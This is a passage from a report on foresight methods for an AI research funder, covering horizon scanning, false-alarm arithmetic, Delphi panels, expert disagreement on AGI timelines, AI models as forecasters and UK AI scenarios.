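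The choice of sources limits what a scan can find. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Spain's RedETS programme, which looks for new health technologies other than drugs, identified 338 between 2016 and 2023. About two-thirds came through three channels: the PubMed database of medical papers, the biomedical press and industry. Each has a slant, since journals are slow and companies prefer to publicise launches. Emerging signals often appear in "grey literature", meaning reports, news and other documents outside academic journals, but *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the quantity of it as a problem. The funder's scanners would want job adverts, company filings, outside evaluators' reports and posts by research staff.

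During collection, each South African panellist searched alone for about four months, reading papers, policy documents and news, and asking colleagues. Working alone makes panellists less likely to all settle on a subject they have just discussed. Each person submitted three or four issues, for a total of 51.

To filter the list, everyone scored all 51 issues out of 1,000, without using the same score twice. They gave low scores to familiar issues and high scores to unfamiliar ones or those about to change sharply. The organisers shuffled the list into four different orders so that tired readers wouldn't all skim the same issues. They converted the scores to ranks, so that one generous scorer couldn't sway the total, and kept 24 issues.

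Clustering groups signals that may have a common cause. In two workshops with 19 data experts, Zable and Verhulst kept developments that came up in both workshops and from several kinds of institution, and set aside anything that reflected one institution's circumstances. This rule reduces noise, but it could work badly for the running example, because the first developer to let agents run most of its experiments would be a single institution with unusual circumstances. A scanner who follows the rule should keep signals from single institutions in a separate pile and reread them at the next scan.

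The South African panel scored the issues again after a seven-hour online meeting, with ten minutes for each issue. For each issue, two "cynics" who had not proposed it examined it critically before the meeting. The group didn't know who the cynics or the proposers were, and the proposer never spoke first. The panel added one issue during the meeting, and the second round of scores reduced the 25 issues to 12. The panel then merged four overlapping issues into two, which left ten.

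Interpretation means working out what the surviving signals imply. The panellists rated how much scientists knew about each of the ten issues and how far society agreed on what to do. They concluded that better science alone could deal with only one. At the hand-over, the scanners give the results to someone with a decision to make, along with each signal's source, date and the next thing to check. Some signals go onto the canvas, and a few may become signposts that the funder agrees in advance to act on.

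### Signals that count against an expectation

An analyst who searches for "AI automates research" will find articles that support the claim. Developers announce what their agents can do, but they have much less reason to announce that they have gone back to doing a task themselves. A scan that relies on announcements will therefore seem to confirm the running example whether or not it is right.

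To avoid this, the funder can ask for signals on both sides and have the scanners look in different places for each. The six signals in the table are invented.

| Signal | Direction | Where it might turn up | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer gives its agents a regular computing budget to spend without sign-off | For | Evaluators' reports, posts by staff | The budget is tiny and covers only routine tests |
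| A developer stops hiring people to run experiments but still hires people to audit them | For | Job adverts | It is cutting costs and needs auditors for a new law |
| An insurer begins to cover losses from experiments that no person approved | For | Insurance trade press | The customers are drug laboratories |
| A developer brings back human approval after agents waste a large amount of computing power | Against | Incident reports, court filings | The rule will last only until it fixes one fault |
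| Research managers complain that checking agents' work takes longer than doing it did | Against | Conference talks, interviews with former staff | They are still learning what to check |
| A developer's research agent asks for approval before every experiment and nobody can switch this off | Against | Product documentation | The restriction applies only to customers |

A signal is evidence for an expectation only if it is more likely to appear when the expectation is right than when it is wrong. The launch of another AI research tool is very weak evidence, because companies would launch such tools either way. A draft law that requires a person to approve each experiment isn't evidence against the running example, because under the stated conditions such a law would void the expectation.

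Collecting only supporting or only opposing signals can badly distort a probability estimate. Suppose the funder starts at 30%, or odds of three to seven, and each of the three supporting signals is twice as likely to appear if the expectation is right as if it is wrong. If all three appear independently, the odds double three times to 24 to seven, a probability of 77%. If the three opposing signals have also appeared and are equally strong, the probability should still be 30%. A scanner who never looked for them would report a 47-point rise in good faith.

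### False alarms

Even an unbiased scan produces mostly false alarms, because few of the signals it collects matter. Suppose scanners gather 1,000 signals, of which 20 matter, and use a good filter that passes 80% of the signals that matter and only 5% of the rest. The filter would pass 16 signals that matter and 49 that don't.

| | Matter | Don't matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the filter | 16 | 49 | 65 |
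| Rejected by the filter | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 65 items that pass the filter, 16 matter. The filter is useful because it raises the share of items that matter from 2% to about 25%, but about three-quarters of the items on the final list will still not matter.

Catching all 20 real signals would raise the real share of the list only to 29%. Cutting the share of false signals that pass from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%, even if the filter caught no more real ones. If the original filter were followed by a second, equally accurate check that made its mistakes independently, about 13 real signals and two false ones would remain, so 84% of the list would be real. But the two checks together would miss about seven of the 20 real signals, and their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if both sets of checkers read the same news.

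A scan is therefore best read as a list of leads. An official who receives 65 "emerging risks" should expect about 49 of them to fade, and the scanners don't yet know which. The length of the list means very little, so finding 65 signs of automated research doesn't show that it is coming. The funder shouldn't cancel fellowships over any one item, but spending a day on each might be worthwhile. That would take about four days of work per real signal, which is little compared with the stakes of a five-year funding decision.

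*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) evaluated the UK's main early warning system for health technologies as if it were a medical test, comparing its predictions of impact with what experts thought of each technology three to five years later. The system had flagged 71% of the technologies that turned out to matter and passed over 73% of those that didn't, but only 14% of the technologies it flagged proved important.

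Those figures imply that about 6% of all the technologies mattered, so a flag raised a technology's chance of mattering from 6% to 14%. Of the technologies that the system passed over, 98% proved unimportant, only slightly more than the 94% of all technologies that did. Simpson and colleagues judged the accuracy acceptable, which seems fair for a service that only has to decide what deserves a closer look. The 71% is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 92%, about what one would expect from five hits out of seven.

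### What became of old scans

Few horizon scanners check their old lists. The reviews that exist come mainly from health and from conservation, where a panel has published a global scan every year since 2009. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) followed up the 15 issues in the first scan.

| Scan | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK health early warning system | 71% of the technologies that mattered | 29% of them | 86% of those flagged |
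| Global conservation scan of 2009 | 5 issues had widespread effects and 6 had moderate ones | No figure | 3 issues had not emerged and 1 had little effect |
| Spanish health scan, 2016 to 2023 | 31% of technologies from its main sources later had a full official assessment | No figure | Unclear |

The conservation panel's successes included microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Its record looks far better than the British health system's, but the tests were different. The conservation panel's issues had ten years to become important, and an issue could count as important partly because scientists and journalists wrote about it a lot. Some of the people who ran the scan also graded it. Sutherland and colleagues examined only the issues on the list, so their review does not show what the panel overlooked in 2009.

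Like forecasts, scans can change the outcomes they are judged on. Simpson and colleagues point out that a successful early warning can help limit the spread of a technology and so look mistaken. Publishing a list of neglected conservation issues draws attention to them, which can make the list look prescient. This second effect can't have been overwhelming, because over the decade the share of conservation organisations working on an issue rose for nine of the 15 and fell for the other six.

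Across ten years of scans, Sutherland and colleagues also found little sign that panellists' expertise determined which topics they chose. This eases the worry that specialists push their own subjects.

The Spanish result is harder to interpret. The scanners identified the technologies three years before the full assessments, which would give a hospital planner useful notice. But the scan may have prompted some of those assessments, and a technology can matter without getting one. The 31% figure also comes from a preliminary analysis.

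For someone scanning for signs of automated AI research, the missing figures in the table matter most. Someone will eventually notice a wrongly flagged signal, after it has wasted some time, but nobody notices a missed one unless they go back and search for it. The funder could ask its scanners to search for missed signals each year by taking the biggest surprises of the previous 12 months and checking whether early signs of them had been rejected or never collected.

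### What current scans expect of AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has reviewed 129 scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025, ranging from the work of small government units to international initiatives. In *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), it concludes that early signals are hard to interpret and that scanners need stronger standards. The German research institute Fraunhofer ISI gathered 64 openly available technology scans from the same years for its *Scan of scans* and contributed the results to the OECD's review, so the two totals shouldn't be added together.

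The OECD names advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering among its key technologies. The same review describes AI as a tool for scanners. This doesn't mean that AI seemed unimportant, because scanners look for developments that people haven't yet recognised, and by the early 2020s almost everyone already knew about AI.

Concerns about AI in the annual conservation scans have become more immediate. Sutherland, Broad and colleagues listed artificial superintelligence in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2016*. The 17th scan, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (2026), instead raised concerns about the use of AI to monitor wildlife. Two of the South African panel's ten issues are also about AI in conservation work. One is that systems that identify animals from photographs or sounds make errors, while fewer ecologists have the field experience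 to catch them. The other is that people with little training can now produce environmental reports that look complete but may be wrong.

Zable and Verhulst's experts expected AI to disrupt the rules on data. Their best example is a navigation app in Taiwan that showed drivers accurate countdowns to the next green light, although the official traffic-light data had never left protected government networks. The company had inferred the timing from where vehicles stopped. A rule about who may see a dataset doesn't help much if someone can infer its contents.

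The European Union uses scans to inform its funding of new technology. FUTURINNOV is a joint project of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Innovation Council, which funds breakthrough companies and research. In one round, the team screened research and innovation outside the EU and scored 30 signals for novelty and impact, especially geopolitical relevance (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

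The team puts such signals on cards, each backed by evidence such as scientific papers, projects or trusted news reports. EU Policy Lab's *Technology Foresight watch at PolyFutures* (2026) describes a workshop where participants picked cards that "resonated with them" and explained why. They placed the cards on a chart of timing against impact and voted on priorities. For the technologies that won the vote, they listed what was pulling each one forward, pushing it and holding it back. Technologies related to energy and semiconductors ranked highest because they support economic independence. On AI, the organisers singled out the use of generative AI to measure and manipulate people's emotions, which they said regulation should stop from spreading quickly.

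Picking cards that resonate is a good way to start a conversation, but it tests expectations poorly because people tend to pick what they already believe. The funder could instead deal the same cards at random, with equal numbers for and against the expectation.

None of these scans covers AI running research, and some were never likely to. The Joint Research Centre grouped the results of an earlier series of scans for the European Innovation Council under headings such as space, quantum technologies, agriculture and solar fuels, with no separate heading for AI. The funder can't learn much about the running example from a general scan, so it would have to commission one on that subject.

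### Scanning with AI

Software is attractive for horizon scanning because the work is largely reading, and software can process far more text than a panel can. In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries for *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Two-thirds used AI in their work. Of those, 69% used it to analyse or cluster trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning, so about 40% of all respondents used AI for scanning.

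Most users applied AI to simple research tasks, and reported that it sped up that work by only about 10 to 15%. When respondents described the benefits in their own words, 39% mentioned saving time and 12% mentioned new ideas. Among people who had used AI for foresight, 43% called it essential or highly useful and 47% called it moderately useful. Among those who hadn't, 16% called it essential or highly useful and 33% called it moderately useful.

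The most common complaint, from 30%, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Another 12% said they couldn't see where a claim came from and ended up auditing the AI's work. One in ten worried about bias towards English-language, Western and historical sources. Respondents also said AI struggled to find unknown or improbable signals, which is a serious defect in a scanning tool. Only 27% of users said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for using AI. In the private sector, 93% of respondents said they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 53% in the public sector.

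The respondents came from the organisers' networks and the Dubai Future Foundation, so they may not be typical. They were describing the tools of mid-2025. Their complaints are opinions, and horizon scanners can easily misjudge the quality of a list.

A proper comparison would require having an AI system and a human panel scan the same field, then waiting several years to see whose list held up. Zhou and colleagues avoided the wait by testing AI on past research. They started with 25 AI research topics that were well established by 2024, such as large language models, and collected about 278,000 papers from 2019 to 2024. They searched these for narrower lines of research that had attracted little attention at first and then grown. Their numerical filter passed 125 candidates. Two of the researchers then checked these by hand and kept 66, so the filter let through many candidates that experts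 rejected, even with the benefit of hindsight.

They then asked seven AI systems to name at least ten early signals for each topic, using only evidence from before 2024. Each system's F1 score combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of the real signals that it found. The imaginary filter in the false-alarm example would score 38%. The best of the seven systems, DeepSeek-R1, scored 10.1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 5.7%. DeepSeek-R1's ten most confident answers for each topic covered only 18.5% of the real signals. The systems usually came close to the right area but named a neighbouring problem or one that was too broad. One system's coverage rose from 6.6% with no searches to 18.2% with eight, then fell to 10.4% with unlimited searches.

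The scores may be too low, because a system got no credit for a good answer that wasn't among the 66. Two judges looked at 100 of the rejected answers and found 57% and 49% of them plausible. But some of the models had probably been trained on text about later developments, which would raise their scores. Nobody gave human experts the same task, so the test can't show whether people would do better, and stronger models have come out since. The test is only weak evidence that AI chooses bad signals, but better evidence that two competent scanners can read the same literature and produce quite different lists.

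Seymour and colleagues, who chose a human panel, explain the trade-off with automated searches. These searches are systematic and cover a lot, but someone has to choose the keywords and filter the results. People can draw on information that isn't online yet and spot an issue before it has a name to search for. Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and colleagues (2023), in *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation*, advise innovation funders to combine language models with human judgement. In the running example, the funder could have an AI system read thousands of job adverts and filings for signals on both sides, run it several times with different instructions, and have people open the original source of everything it returns.

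### Whether scans only find what people already discuss

Critics say that scanners mostly rediscover what their sources are already discussing, and some evidence supports them. The 30 signals in the second volume of the Joint Research Centre's *Eyes on the Future* come from a review of other organisations' reports. Zhou and colleagues took the topics they treated as mature from a Joint Research Centre report on weak signals in 2024. One of these was large language models, on which they found about 22,800 papers since 2019. ChatGPT had been famous for more than a year by then, so the report didn't identify language models early.

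A signal can be familiar to one group and new to another. The conservation panel defined its task in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* as a search for threats and opportunities "not well recognized within a particular field". By that definition, an issue that chemists have discussed for years can be a good find for people who manage nature reserves. The research funder would likewise benefit if its scanners noticed something that every engineer at an AI company already knew.

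This defence doesn't work when someone uses a scan as evidence for an expectation. If five reports mention that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising faster, and all five rely on METR's estimate, the scanners have found one signal. Counting it as five would make the expectation in the running example look much better supported than it is. AI tools can make this worse, because they are good at finding many versions of the same story. Zable and Verhulst acknowledge a similar problem among human experts, who tend to converge in groups on whatever is worrying everyone at the time.

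Scanners can limit the damage by tracing every signal to whoever first observed it and merging cards with the same origin. They can also ask panellists, as Seymour and colleagues did, whether they had already heard of each issue. If nearly everyone had heard of nearly everything, the scan has mostly collected common knowledge and its sources need to change. Capping the share of cards taken from other people's scans would also help.

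Some developments leave no public trace. Only a few companies could make the running example come true, and they decide privately how much freedom to give their agents. Job adverts and filings may hint at those decisions months later, but the funder would learn more, and sooner, by asking people who have seen how the companies work.

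## Expert panels and the sources of disagreement

If the funder gathers several people who know how AI companies work, the most senior or talkative one can determine the group's answer. The Delphi method's anonymous rounds are meant to prevent this.

### How a Delphi panel works

The organisers start by wording the question and choosing the panel. Dannemand Andersen and colleagues advise innovation funders to select the experts carefully, give everyone a distinct role and use a professional team to run the survey. In the first round, each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers calculate the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, and ask the experts outside the quartiles to explain their views. In the next round, all the experts see the figures and the anonymous explanations, then revise or keep their answers.

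The organisers should choose a stopping rule in advance. A common rule is to stop when answers hardly change between rounds. Stopping only when the experts agree is a worse rule, because it pressures people who have good reasons to differ, although Dannemand Andersen and colleagues describe consensus as the aim of the method.

Suppose the funder asks seven experts by what year the five-part version of the running example is as likely as not to have come true. The organisers will stop once the median moves by no more than a year. The answers here are invented.

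| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, engineer at an AI company | 2027 | 2028 | Accepts that developers need time to build checks |
| B, engineer at another AI company | 2028 | 2028 | |
| C, outside evaluator | 2029 | 2029 | |
| D, academic researcher | 2031 | 2031 | |
| E, academic researcher | 2034 | 2032 | None given |
| F, official | 2040 | 2034 | None given |
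| G, economist | 2060 | 2040 | Had thought that setting a budget counted as approving experiments |
| Median | 2031 | 2031 | |
| Quartiles | 2028 and 2040 | 2028 and 2034 | |

The median hasn't moved, so the organisers stop. The gap between the quartiles has halved from twelve years to six, but only because F moved six years from 2040 without giving a reason. G's revision had no effect on the quartiles, but it was more useful because it exposed an ambiguity in the question.

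The panel also came no closer to agreement about 2028, the date that matters to the funder. Two of the seven experts chose that year or earlier in both rounds. That share isn't the probability of the event happening by 2028, because D could think the odds reach even in 2031 and still see a 30% chance by 2028. The questionnaire should include a direct question about that probability.

### Agreement and accuracy

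Experts can agree and still be wrong, so researchers test Delphi on questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these experiments in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average answer of people working separately in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured group methods.

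That is a good record, but many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, and often showed participants only statistics between rounds, not one another's reasons. It is uncertain how much of the gain would carry over to specialists estimating when an unprecedented event might happen.

The usual explanation for the gain is that people who know more tend to keep their answers, while people who know less move towards the median, which pulls the median towards the truth. Seeing other people's reasons also seems to help. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who saw others' reasons changed their answers less readily than people who saw only statistics, but their changes were more often improvements.

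Critics have long suspected that much of the change in panellists' answers between rounds is conformity. Harold Sackman made this case in 1974 in a report for RAND, where Delphi began. Three years earlier, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant had described a Delphi on the goals of a school of education in which the organisers gave false feedback that made one of the lowest-rated items look popular. In the next round, the panel rated it well above average.

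Conforming to the group median can still improve a forecast, since the median tends to be more accurate than individual forecasts. But a panellist who correctly expected much faster progress on AI benchmarks than the others did would have come under pressure to predict slower progress.

Sarma and colleagues note that superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured discussion. Organisers can make false agreement easier to spot by publishing the first-round answers next to the final ones and asking everyone who changed their answer to explain why.

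### Sorting a disagreement

Sarma and colleagues think it is more important for decision-makers to know what experts disagree about than to have a consensus. Experts can differ over definitions, facts, models (how they think one thing leads to another) or values, and there is a way to test for each.

| Source | Test | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Give both sides the same precise wording and ask again | Does setting a budget count as approving an experiment? |
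| Facts | Show both sides the same evidence | How much computing power do agents already control? |
| Models | Ask what each side expects if a particular event happens | If agents become reliable, will developers hand over control within a year? |
| Values | See whether people with the same probability would decide differently | Is a shortage of safety researchers worse than some wasted fellowships? |

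Starting with definitions makes sense because two people can't usefully compare evidence for a claim they read differently. Disagreements about values come last because evidence won't settle them. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a government official and a venture capitalist accept the same forecast but weigh security risks against innovation differently.

#### Three cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion. Sarma and colleagues identify three cruxes behind forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

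The capability crux is whether bigger versions of today's systems will be enough. People who think so point to scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. This relationship has held over several orders of magnitude. Doubters reply that today's systems lack abilities such as causal reasoning, or that developers will run out of high-quality human text, by one estimate between 2026 and 2032. Some add that these systems can't invent the designs that would replace them.

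Recent evidence on that last claim is mixed. OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem shows that AI can solve a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve, but in Owen and Bye's test, two models did not come close to finding a training method that people had recently invented. Sarma and colleagues would watch whether models from training runs of $10 billion or more do well on unfamiliar problems.

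Experts also disagree about diffusion, or how quickly AGI would change the economy. People who expect slow change point out that American factories took two to four decades after they began adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains. Those who expect faster change reply that software spreads almost instantly and that a capable enough AI could solve the problems slowing its own adoption. Current statistics can't settle this, because even a technology that eventually transforms the economy may show little effect early on.

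The takeoff crux is how fast AI would improve after reaching human level, and part of the disagreement is about definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if the economy doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which would still be extremely fast by historical standards. Two people who both predict a slow takeoff could therefore expect very different rates of change.

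The running example depends mainly on the capability crux. Diffusion through the wider economy matters less because only one developer has to hand over its experiments, and takeoff matters less because it concerns what happens afterwards. So an engineer and an economist who disagree strongly about takeoff might still give the running example the same probability.

#### Same question, different models

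Experts can disagree widely even when they use the same definition and much the same evidence. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* is a conversation between two of the institute's researchers at the time, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose timelines to major milestones differed by a factor of two or three. For US economic growth above 5% a year, Erdil's median was 2055 to 2060 and Barnett's was 2035 to 2040, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

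Erdil expected common sense, agency and physical tasks to be much harder for AI than maths or coding. This disagreement was about models of AI progress, so more careful wording would not have removed it.

### Legg's 2027 and Erdil's 2040

Different definitions can account for much of the apparent gap between two forecasts. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Two days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a conversation with Erdil, who now also works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Legg thinks Minimal AGI is more likely than not by the end of 2027, so the two dates look about 13 years apart.

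The dates refer to different things. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports Legg's definitions from an earlier interview. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and Legg expected it three to six years after Minimal AGI. Adding that to 2027 gives 2030 to 2033, which narrows the 13-year gap to seven to ten years. On this rough count, the difference in definitions explains at least three to six years of the gap, or about a quarter to a half.

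They may explain more, depending on what full automation means. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil described AI that could do "literally everything" people can do remotely. If full automation also includes physical work, or requires AI to be doing the work rather than just able to do it, companies would need extra years to build robots and reorganise. Allowing five years for this would cut the gap to between two and five years, and allowing the decades that electricity took would remove it.

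One person could consistently believe both statements. The quickest way to find out how far Legg and Erdil disagree would be to ask Erdil for his probability of Minimal AGI before 2028 and Legg for his median date for full automation.

The terms also shift over time. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, discusses an earlier post by Legg that said AGI was not far off. Marcus objected that Legg's standard, beating typical human performance, was not quite the one they had discussed publicly the year before. The dates can be ambiguous too. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* gives Legg's September 2026 forecast as 50% "by 2028", which might include 2028, whereas "before 2028" can't. Legg's test for Minimal AGI also requires human teams to search for weak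 points for months without finding any, so a system capable of passing could exist in December 2027 without anyone being able to confirm it until 2028.

Erdil's disagreement with Kokotajlo is easier to interpret, because both were answering the same question. Each estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI will speed up AI research enough to produce systems better than any human expert. Kokotajlo said over 50% and Erdil about 20%. Erdil doubts that better AI can keep accelerating research for long on a fixed supply of computing power, so the two differ in their models of AI progress. Both think the world needs a plan whichever forecast is right, but Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially.

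### When a panel misreads itself

Experts can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents estimated how likely such systems were by 2040, then guessed their own group's median answer.

| Group | People | Average guess | Actual median |
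|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts' 18-point error was the only one that Caviola and Saad could distinguish from chance, though the last two groups were too small for a proper test. They suggest that respondents may have believed they had special insight, or that experts who expect digital minds soon avoid saying so, which makes the view seem rarer than it is. They also suggest that the survey may have attracted people with unusually high estimates. If so, the guess of 32% might describe the wider field better than the survey does.

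In an open meeting, a misreading like this can reinforce itself. Suppose a group's true median is 50%, but everyone believes the others are at 32% and states a figure halfway between that and their own view. The stated median would be 41%, which would seem to confirm to everyone that their colleagues are more cautious than they are. Delphi's anonymous first round helps prevent this because experts commit to an answer before seeing anyone else's.

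The funder would run a similar risk if it asked a single AI expert what the field thinks. It would do better to ask every panellist for both their own probability and their guess at the panel's median. A large difference between the two may mean that people are holding back or that the panel is unusual. Caviola and Saad based participants' pay partly on their guesses at the median. This is a practical way to reward care when nobody will know the real answer for decades, but it rewards predicting colleagues' answers rather than predicting the future.

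### AI models as panellists

A funder short of time might fill some panel seats with AI models, which can answer in minutes. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Given four possible methods, GPT-5.4 identified the one behind an advance 79% of the time. But when asked whether a specific result would appear by a given date, no model did much better than chance, and always answering "no" would have beaten all six.

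The models were also overconfident on these yes-or-no questions. Their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 16 to 31 percentage points on average (calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.31). An organiser would therefore be wrong to give confident answers more weight.

The models also dated advances too late, by a median of four months for Llama 3.3 and 26 months for GPT-4o. This is partly because every advance in the test had happened by March 2026, which left far more room to guess too late than too early. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would have seemed to guess late. The yes-or-no questions were also very narrow, because the researchers wrote the false claims by altering real results. A poor score on them is only weak evidence of how models would handle a broad question like the running example.

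The researchers also gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence on 100 AI-related advances. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. Many of the events had already happened when people answered, although the researchers told them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how people would do against current models.

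Models have done better on broader questions about world events. In October 2025 the best model in ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, still trailed superforecasters, but the institute's trend line projected that models would match them around the end of 2026.

Even an accurate model shouldn't get several votes. Adding three copies of a model that answers 2034 to the first round of the invented panel would move the median from 2031 to 2034, although the copies represent only one opinion. Different models may not be independent either, since their developers train them on much of the same text, including published forecasts. It would be safer to report a model's probability separately and have it write objections to the panel's median for the experts to consider between rounds.

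### Panels drawn from the industry

Many of the people who know most about AI developers work for them or own shares in them. Critics object that a panel of such people will share the industry's assumptions. Anonymity can't solve this, because experts who answer separately can still start from the same beliefs.

Sarma and colleagues partly support this objection. They point out that the companies investing the most in AI often make the boldest predictions, so their spending isn't independent confirmation of their forecasts. They want forecasting bodies to be independent of the companies and to include people such as historians of technology and econometricians. They also state openly that their own analysis largely assumes that investment and progress will continue. Panellists who all share an assumption like this may not think to mention it.

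However, excluding insiders would probably have made recent forecasts worse, since AI experts and company leaders made the most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison. Those forecasts were mostly about what AI can do. Engineers don't have the same advantage in predicting how quickly hospitals will adopt a tool or what a legislature will forbid, so the panel needs other people for those questions.

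The funder can include both groups and report their answers separately. In the second round of the invented panel, both engineers chose 2028, while the other five experts had a median of 2032. The overall median of 2031 does not show this difference. If the engineers know something about how their companies use agents, an outside evaluator with access to the companies may be able to confirm it. If both sides accept the same facts and still differ, the funder can build scenarios around the disagreement.

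## Scenarios

The funder has to choose early in 2027, long before anyone can tell whether the engineers or the other experts on its panel were right. Scenarios let it work through the choice under each assumption.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. It combines particular outcomes on the critical uncertainties, which are the factors that are both very important and very hard to predict. "There is a 30% chance that AI systems will run most AI research by the end of 2028" is a forecast, which can be scored when 2028 ends. A scenario in which AI systems do run most AI research would describe how that came about, who checks the results, and what became of the people who used to run the experiments.

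Visions and worst cases also describe futures, but people choose them for different reasons than they choose scenarios. A vision is a future that somebody wants. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) includes one, with personalised teaching and faster drug design, but keeps it separate from the scenarios because many experts thought the country would need new policies to achieve it. Planners choose a worst case for the harm it would do, to test whether a plan would still work, and it doesn't have to be likely. The office lists radical outcomes separately as "wildcards". In one, technology companies can influence world events at least as effectively as governments.

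### Building a set

Many planners build scenarios by morphological analysis, which the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s to search for new designs such as jet engines. They list the critical uncertainties and give each one two plausible but extreme outcomes. Then they write out every combination, strike out those whose outcomes couldn't occur together, and choose a few of the rest that differ as much as possible from one another.

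Suppose the uncertainties are the speed of AI progress, how widely employers adopt AI, and how many jobs it displaces. If each has two possible outcomes, there are eight combinations.

| AI progress | Adoption | Job displacement | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Low | Low | Yes |
| Slow | Low | High | No |
| Slow | High | Low | Yes |
| Slow | High | High | Yes |
| Fast | Low | Low | Yes |
| Fast | Low | High | No |
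| Fast | High | Low | Yes |
| Fast | High | High | Yes |

The planners rule out low adoption with high job displacement, reasoning that AI can't replace many workers if few employers use it. This removes two of the eight combinations, one with slow progress and one with fast, and leaves six. Six is still a lot for a workshop, so they might keep only slow progress with little change, fast progress with high adoption and heavy job losses, and fast progress with low adoption.

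An expert can more easily say whether fast progress fits with low adoption than whether five or six outcomes all fit together. Checking pairs also saves work as the list of uncertainties grows. Nine two-way uncertainties give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of outcomes, and ruling out a single pair removes a quarter of the combinations. However, checking pairs can miss some contradictions, since three outcomes may clash even when any two of them are compatible.

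### The UK government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. It consulted over 70 experts from industry, universities and government. They began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and the geopolitical context.

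Each of the five had two extremes. For capability, one was AI that only answered requests under human oversight, and the other was an early form of artificial general intelligence that set its own goals and improved itself. The office called these extremes unrealistically simple but needed them to keep the number of combinations manageable, at 32. The team checked every outcome against every other and eliminated the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found the most diverse and interesting. Such a vote doesn't measure how likely a future is, and it may favour dramatic ones.

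Next the team wrote a story for each of the five and scored it from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The stories contain no new UK policy, because officials were going to use them to test policies. The office also left out largely benign futures, since most of its experts believed that a good outcome would require government action.

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a rewritten set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, with the AI Security Institute and the technology department. The new set separates job displacement from adoption, because reviewers had objected to combining how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. It now has six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale whose ends mark the plausible range for 2030. Four of the five new scenarios are based on old ones.

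| Scenario | Set | Capability | Access | Safety | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 2023 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | | 3 |
| Slow Burn | 2026 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 2023 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | | 2 |
| Open Frontier | 2026 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 2023 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | | 1 |
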